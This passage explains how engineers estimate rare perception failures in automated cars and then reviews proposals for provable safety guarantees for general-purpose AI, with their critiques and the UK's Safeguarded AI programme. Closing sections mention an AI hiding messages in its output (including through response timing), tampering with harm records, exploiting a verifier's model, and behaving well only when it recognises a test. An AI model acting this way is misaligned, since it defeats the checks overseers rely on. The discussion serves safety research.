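An ordinary simulation would need about 260,000 runs to be as accurate. The advantage of importance sampling grows as failures become rarer. If the car misses only one obstacle in 100 each time it looks, it collides once in a million approaches. Importance sampling with the same altered rates still has a typical error of 3% after 1,000 runs, whereas an ordinary simulation would need about a billion runs to match that.

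In this example, the engineers could even set all three miss rates to 1. Every run would then end in a collision with a weight of 0.004, and a single run would give the exact answer. This works because there is only one way to collide and the engineers know what it is.

An estimate that leaves out a way to fail can be badly wrong and still look precise. The version of the car that meets fog on 10% of approaches collides with a probability of 0.026. If, for example, the altered simulation raises the miss rates but produces fog in only one run out of 10,000, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 runs include no fog. Without fog, the estimate will be about 0.0004, sixty times too low, with an apparent error of only 3%.

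Another technique, called splitting, keeps the original probabilities and restarts the simulation from runs that have already come closer to failure. The engineers simulate 1,000 approaches, and about 400 reach medium range without a detection. They start 1,000 new runs from those, and about 200 reach short range without a detection. They then start 1,000 more from short range, and about 50 collide. Multiplying the three fractions gives an estimated collision probability of $0.4 \times 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.004$ per approach. The engineers need a way to measure how close a run is to failure, but they don't need to know which errors to make more likely.

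### Making dangerous errors more common

Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues published the best-known use of importance sampling for driving in *Nature* in 2023. They trained simulated road users to make dangerous manoeuvres, such as cutting in, at the moments when these matter most. Because nearly all driving is uneventful, they kept only the critical moments in the training data. Importance weights correct the results for the unusually dangerous traffic. They tested a real automated car on physical tracks with this simulated traffic around it, and estimated that their method was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. The method makes other road users more dangerous but leaves perception errors at their usual frequency.

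Craig Innes and Subramanian Ramamoorthy of the University of Edinburgh applied the idea to perception in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling of Perception Error Models*. They replaced the detector with a perception error model like Piazzoni and colleagues', so the tests don't depend on artificial camera images that may not look real. The model also includes a probability for every error, which engineers can alter.

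Each approach involves many images, and it isn't obvious which missed detections lead to a crash. Innes and Ramamoorthy's method therefore learns the altered error rates in rounds. In each round, it simulates some runs, finds those that came closest to violating the safety rule, and makes the errors in those runs more likely. The altered rates depend on the state, so a miss can become more likely at one distance than another. In tests on a camera-based automatic braking system, the method estimated the failure probability accurately with a practical number of simulations. The results depended on how closeness to a violation was measured, because a poor measure can steer the search towards runs that look dangerous but are extremely unlikely to happen.

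Harrison Delecki, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues have since used a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators, to look for overlooked failures. They train it in rounds to produce runs ever closer to failure. On several simulated robots and vehicles, it found more of the distinct ways to fail than earlier methods did. It is still limited to failures that the simulator can produce.

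### Errors in the simulator

Simulation can play a large part in approving a vehicle. The JRC describes a method in which engineers simulate traffic scenarios with realistic sensor errors and weight each scenario by how often it occurs. It warns that the results depend on an accurate and sufficiently complete description of the scenarios and the errors. The UN rules require manufacturers to show that their virtual tests are credible.

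Small errors in a simulator compound over repeated looks. Suppose the simulator uses a miss rate of 0.01 per look for the braking car, but the true rate is 0.02. The calculated collision probability is then one in a million, while the true probability is eight in a million. More runs would make the calculated figure more precise but would not correct this error.

Causes of collision that the simulator omits are a worse problem. Suppose that one approach in 100,000 involves smoke so thick that the car always hits the obstacle, and the simulator has no smoke. The smoke adds 10 in a million to the collision probability, which brings the true figure to 11 in a million. By the zero-failure rule, the engineers would need about three million real approaches without a collision from an omitted cause to show with 95% confidence that all such causes together add less than one in a million.

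Engineers can reduce this problem by replaying recordings from real drives, which the JRC lists as another acceptable method. The recordings include smoke if the cars encountered any. But the other road users in a recording can't react if the new software brakes where the old software didn't, and the recordings may not include the rarest events.

### Multiplying the rates of components

The third method in the JRC's guidance divides the target among components, much as Mobileye proposed for its subsystems. Suppose a car has ten encounters an hour in which it must brake. Its perception component misses one in 10,000, a separate backup system fails to brake in one of 1,000, and a tenth of the resulting collisions are fatal. If the two systems fail independently, the death rate is

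$$10 \times 10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} \times 0.1 = 10^{-7}\ \text{per hour}$$

which is the EU's indicative figure. By the zero-failure rule, the engineers need 30,000 encounters to test perception and 3,000 to test the backup. That comes to 3,300 hours of driving, compared with 30 million hours for a direct test. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so for 95% confidence in both they would need about a quarter more.

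Multiplying the inputs therefore gives a death rate that easily meets the target, but errors in some inputs matter much more than errors in others. If collisions are fatal twice as often as the engineers think, the death rate doubles, but if the backup fails whenever perception does, the death rate is 1,000 times the target. The result therefore depends mostly on the assumption that the backup and perception fail independently, and the 3,300 hours provide almost no evidence for that assumption.

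Hardware engineers also multiply failure probabilities to meet the targets in ISO 26262, but they have better grounds for doing so. Manufacturers can test thousands of identical chips to measure how often they wear out, and engineers can give two computers separate power supplies and wiring so that one fault is less likely to disable both. Two detectors looking at the same foggy street can both fail because of the fog, even if their hardware is separate.

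To measure how often the backup fails when perception has missed something, the engineers need 3,000 such encounters. At one miss in 10,000 encounters, collecting them would take 30 million encounters, or three million hours of driving. That much driving used to be out of reach, but Waymo's driverless miles now amount to about nine million hours, assuming an average speed of 30 miles per hour. An operator of that size could check the assumption directly, as long as it can identify the encounters that perception missed from its records and its software doesn't change too much during the collection.

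## Could the same kind of guarantee cover general-purpose AI?

A driving system performs one task, and most of its dangerous failures involve collisions. General-purpose AI systems answer questions, write software and operate other computers, so they could cause harms ranging from a wrong dose of medicine to a cyberattack. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that the most capable systems should still come with quantitative safety guarantees, because tests can find failures but can't show that none remain. For example, OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release.

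Their framework has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. For the braking car, these are the Markov chain, the formula that rules out a collision, and the model checker. The AI can remain a black box if the verifier checks each output before it takes effect, much as a shield checks a vehicle's actions.

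When there are grounds for assigning probabilities, the world model contains a distribution over possible models, which Dalrymple and colleagues call Bayesian uncertainty. Otherwise, it contains a set of possibilities without probabilities, like the open choices in a Markov decision process. They call this Knightian uncertainty and suggest using it for human behaviour, because a program that could predict people accurately would itself be a very powerful AI.

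The world model can also be wrong. If this happens with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, an AI that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 in 1,000, this bound is only 0.37 after 1,000 steps. Raising it to 0.99 would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 1 in 100,000. Nobody knows how to measure $\varepsilon$ for situations that have never occurred, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create them.

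### Levels of rigour

They grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | Machine-learned models of cause and effect, tested against scientists' own models |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully checked |
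| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are valid simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

Level 5 suits claims such as "this program never outputs a negative number", but not claims about collisions. Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-built models, including some for self-driving cars, at level 4 or 5. That seems high for models of perception. The braking car's miss rates come from test images rather than physics, so level 3 fits better.

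The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10. Level 0 gives no quantitative guarantee, and levels 1 to 5 are increasingly systematic testing. Methods at levels 6 and 7 would cover every input if they ran forever, and level 8 adds a figure for how much remains uncovered after a finite time. Level 9 requires a bound on the probability of failure that is certain to be correct for the world model, and level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read. A model checker can reach level 9 even if its world model leaves out fog.

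### Proofs as a condition for running AI

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) had already proposed a stronger programme. Powerful AI would run only as proof-carrying code, which is software with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Chips would block any other code, and devices such as drones and DNA synthesizers would check a proof before acting. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a 300-line program can check one, so people could safely use proofs written by an AI they don't trust.

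Tegmark and Omohundro consider neural networks too messy to verify, so they would use AI to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes doing this for a small network that had learned to add numbers. He also argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them.

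They call their approach the only path to guaranteed control, based on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every situation a set of axioms allows can be proved from those axioms. Computers have a finite number of states, so if no proof of safety exists, some sequence of events must violate safety, and a powerful AI may find it. This argument works for a computer with known rules, because somebody could in principle check every state. It doesn't extend to harm outside the computer, because nobody has a complete set of axioms for a street or a human body.

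The programme also depends on accurate information about the physical world, and Tegmark and Omohundro list provably valid sensors among the unsolved problems. Even if a camera is tamper-proof, fog may block its view.

### Bounding harm when the true theory is unknown

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) asks how to bound the probability of harm when several theories fit the data. Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the probability of harm, the others can outweigh that member. If it always uses the highest estimate, one far-fetched theory can block every action. They therefore use the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible.

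Suppose an AI wants to run a command on a power company's computer, and there are three theories about what the command does:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Probability of harm if true |
|---|---|---|
| It only reads data | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| It restarts a server | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| It disconnects part of the grid | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The average probability of harm is about 0.009. In the method, a theory is plausible if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that theory and all more probable ones. The third theory is excluded when $\alpha$ is 0.05, which gives a bound of 0.03, but included when $\alpha$ is 0.005, which raises the bound to 0.5.

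The guarantee depends on $p$, the true theory's probability before any data came in. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta p$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory always stays in the plausible set and the bound is never too low. This holds because the inverse of the true theory's probability doesn't increase on average, so it is unlikely ever to grow by a large factor. Ville's theorem, which also underlies barrier certificates, makes this precise. The data don't have to be independent.

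An $\alpha$ of 0.005 gives 95% confidence only if $p$ was above 10%, and an $\alpha$ of 0.05 never does. If $p$ was one in a million, the same confidence requires an $\alpha$ below 5 in 100 million, which lets in many alarming theories. If the true theory wasn't on the list, there is no guarantee.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated game in which an agent chooses one of ten actions at each of up to 25 steps and dies if a reward is too high. With a small $\alpha$, the method blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With a large $\alpha$, the agent often died, and the bound was below the true risk for most actions that had a 50% chance of killing it, even though the bound held for most actions overall.

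Records of harm can also be wrong. A theory that predicts harm and a theory that predicts *recorded* harm fit the data equally well until the recording fails. With a small enough $\alpha$, the plausible set probably contains both theories, so an AI could still avoid tampering with the records if the true theory counts tampering as harmful. Bengio and colleagues leave several problems open, including how to calculate the probabilities for realistic theories and how to stop an agent from exploiting errors in the estimates.

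### Is the physical world too complicated to model?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers formally verified software on the Perseverance Mars lander, but only against bugs in the code. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk. Dickson adds that no self-driving car comes with a proof that it won't crash, although such a proof would be worth a lot of money.

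Dickson also criticises the promise of a 0% failure rate. Martinez Suñe replied that Dalrymple and colleagues' specifications can allow a stated probability of harm. The criticism fits Tegmark and Omohundro better, since they write about things an AI provably cannot do.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", answers the main objection in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), arguing that a world model has to be correct but doesn't have to be exact. For example, the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. Cleaveland and colleagues' conservative models of a car's detector work the same way, and they agreed with the safety measured in a simulator. But a model can be too conservative to be useful. Peper and colleagues' coarsest model could guarantee almost nothing.

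Zac Hatfield-Dodds criticised the approach in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. In a comment on Ammann's article, Hatfield-Dodds also called the claim that cautious models of more complicated systems would be useful "risible" and asked for a demonstration. Hatfield-Dodds thought run-time monitoring was an excellent idea, but said it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. Monitoring would still have a point, however, because a guarantee rests on assumptions, and a monitor can check whether some of them still hold.

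Omohundro, in a reply to Dickson, argued that known physics covers everything in ordinary life and that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. A reader objected that nobody could use fundamental laws alone to predict how water freezes under pressure. Similarly, engineers can't calculate from the laws of optics how often a perception network will miss a pedestrian in the rain, so they have to measure it.

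### Can anyone measure the starting state?

Even a perfect model needs data about starting conditions. Dickson cites a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that physics can't show whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

Ammann replies that a model can start from a range of states. Reachability analysis does this for vehicles, and it works well when the system keeps uncertainty small. The car in the lane-keeping example halves its distance from the centre at every step if its estimates are correct, so uncertainty about its starting position soon matters little. If uncertainty doubled at every step, one millimetre would grow to more than a kilometre in 20 steps. Ammann accepts this limit and recommends the approach for well-understood systems that aren't dominated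 by chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

### Biology and people

Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesizers that require a proof of safety. Dickson argues that showing that a new virus is harmless would require simulating the 36 trillion cells of a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

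Both published replies narrow the task. Ammann would check only whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, by modelling each pair of viral and cell-surface proteins. Ammann concedes that this is beyond current abilities. The check would also block some useful gene therapies, and it would not cover another danger that Dickson mentions, inserting harmful DNA directly into cells with gene-editing tools. Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's article, proposes that a biosafety board choose a list of permitted sequences. Engineers would then have to prove only that the machine refuses everything else. That is much more realistic, but the safety of the permitted sequences would rest on the board's judgment rather than on a proof.

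Dickson asks whose minds a model would have to include to show that a chatbot's answer won't mislead anyone. Ammann agrees that the approach isn't promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what individual people do. To stop an AI from hiding harmful messages in its work, Ammann suggests accepting a solution only if it comes with a proof that no other solution is correct. The AI could then choose only between giving that solution and declining, which conveys at most one bit of information. A commenter points out that the AI could also convey information by varying how long it takes to answer.

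### Proofs about software are becoming cheaper

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs sooner than with models of the world, and progress since then fits that expectation. In May 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao) described verified code as still too expensive for most production software, although language models can speed up the work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the company's AI model Claude has since written a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days.

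Claude wrote 13 million lines for that proof and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Engineers had already verified real software, such as the operating system kernel seL4, but the work took so much labour that it was hard to scale up. In early 2025, Ammann argued that AI could remove this obstacle, since its success rate on one standard theorem-proving benchmark had risen from 26% to 63% in a year.

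Proofs about software are possible because programming languages, unlike the physical world, come with exact rules. Even if an AI proved that the braking car's software brakes whenever its detector reports an obstacle, the car would still hit one obstacle in 250, because those collisions happen when the detector reports nothing.

Even proving that a program won't harm other software can be infeasible. Another reader of Dickson's article gave the example of proving that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database somewhere on the internet. The proof would need a model of every system the program might contact.

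### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on these ideas through its *Safeguarded AI* programme, which has a budget of £59 million. Its aims in 2024 were to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

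Both plans have changed. ARIA stopped a competition for a dedicated machine-learning team, explaining that the AI abilities it needed would probably arrive anyway (ARIA, 2025). Ammann has since taken over the programme from Dalrymple. Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million for machine learning to tools for writing models and proofs. It also describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

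ARIA is backing eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for widely used software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Its plans still include energy, transport and medical devices, but it is starting with software, where an exact model is easiest to get.

### Why driving is the easier case

Engineers can define an unsafe event for a car as coming within 5 metres of an obstacle, and they can measure the distance, but "harm" has no such definition. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable substitute may stop matching what people mean by harm once a capable AI starts optimizing for it. Engineers can also label the true state in a driving image and count the detector's errors, whereas it may take years to find out whether a piece of advice was harmful.

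Worst-case analysis is also more useful for driving than for general-purpose AI. A pedestrian can move only a few metres in a second, so a model can include every possible movement and still show that a slow car is safe. But a person could do almost anything with an AI's answer, which makes it hard to show that the answer is safe in the worst case.

Finally, a car's detector doesn't behave differently because it is being tested, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an advanced AI might recognise a test and behave well only then. Its test results would be as misleading as data from an attacker who chooses the errors. Checking every output avoids relying on those results. But the check is only as good as the world model, and a capable AI might find outputs whose harm the model leaves out.
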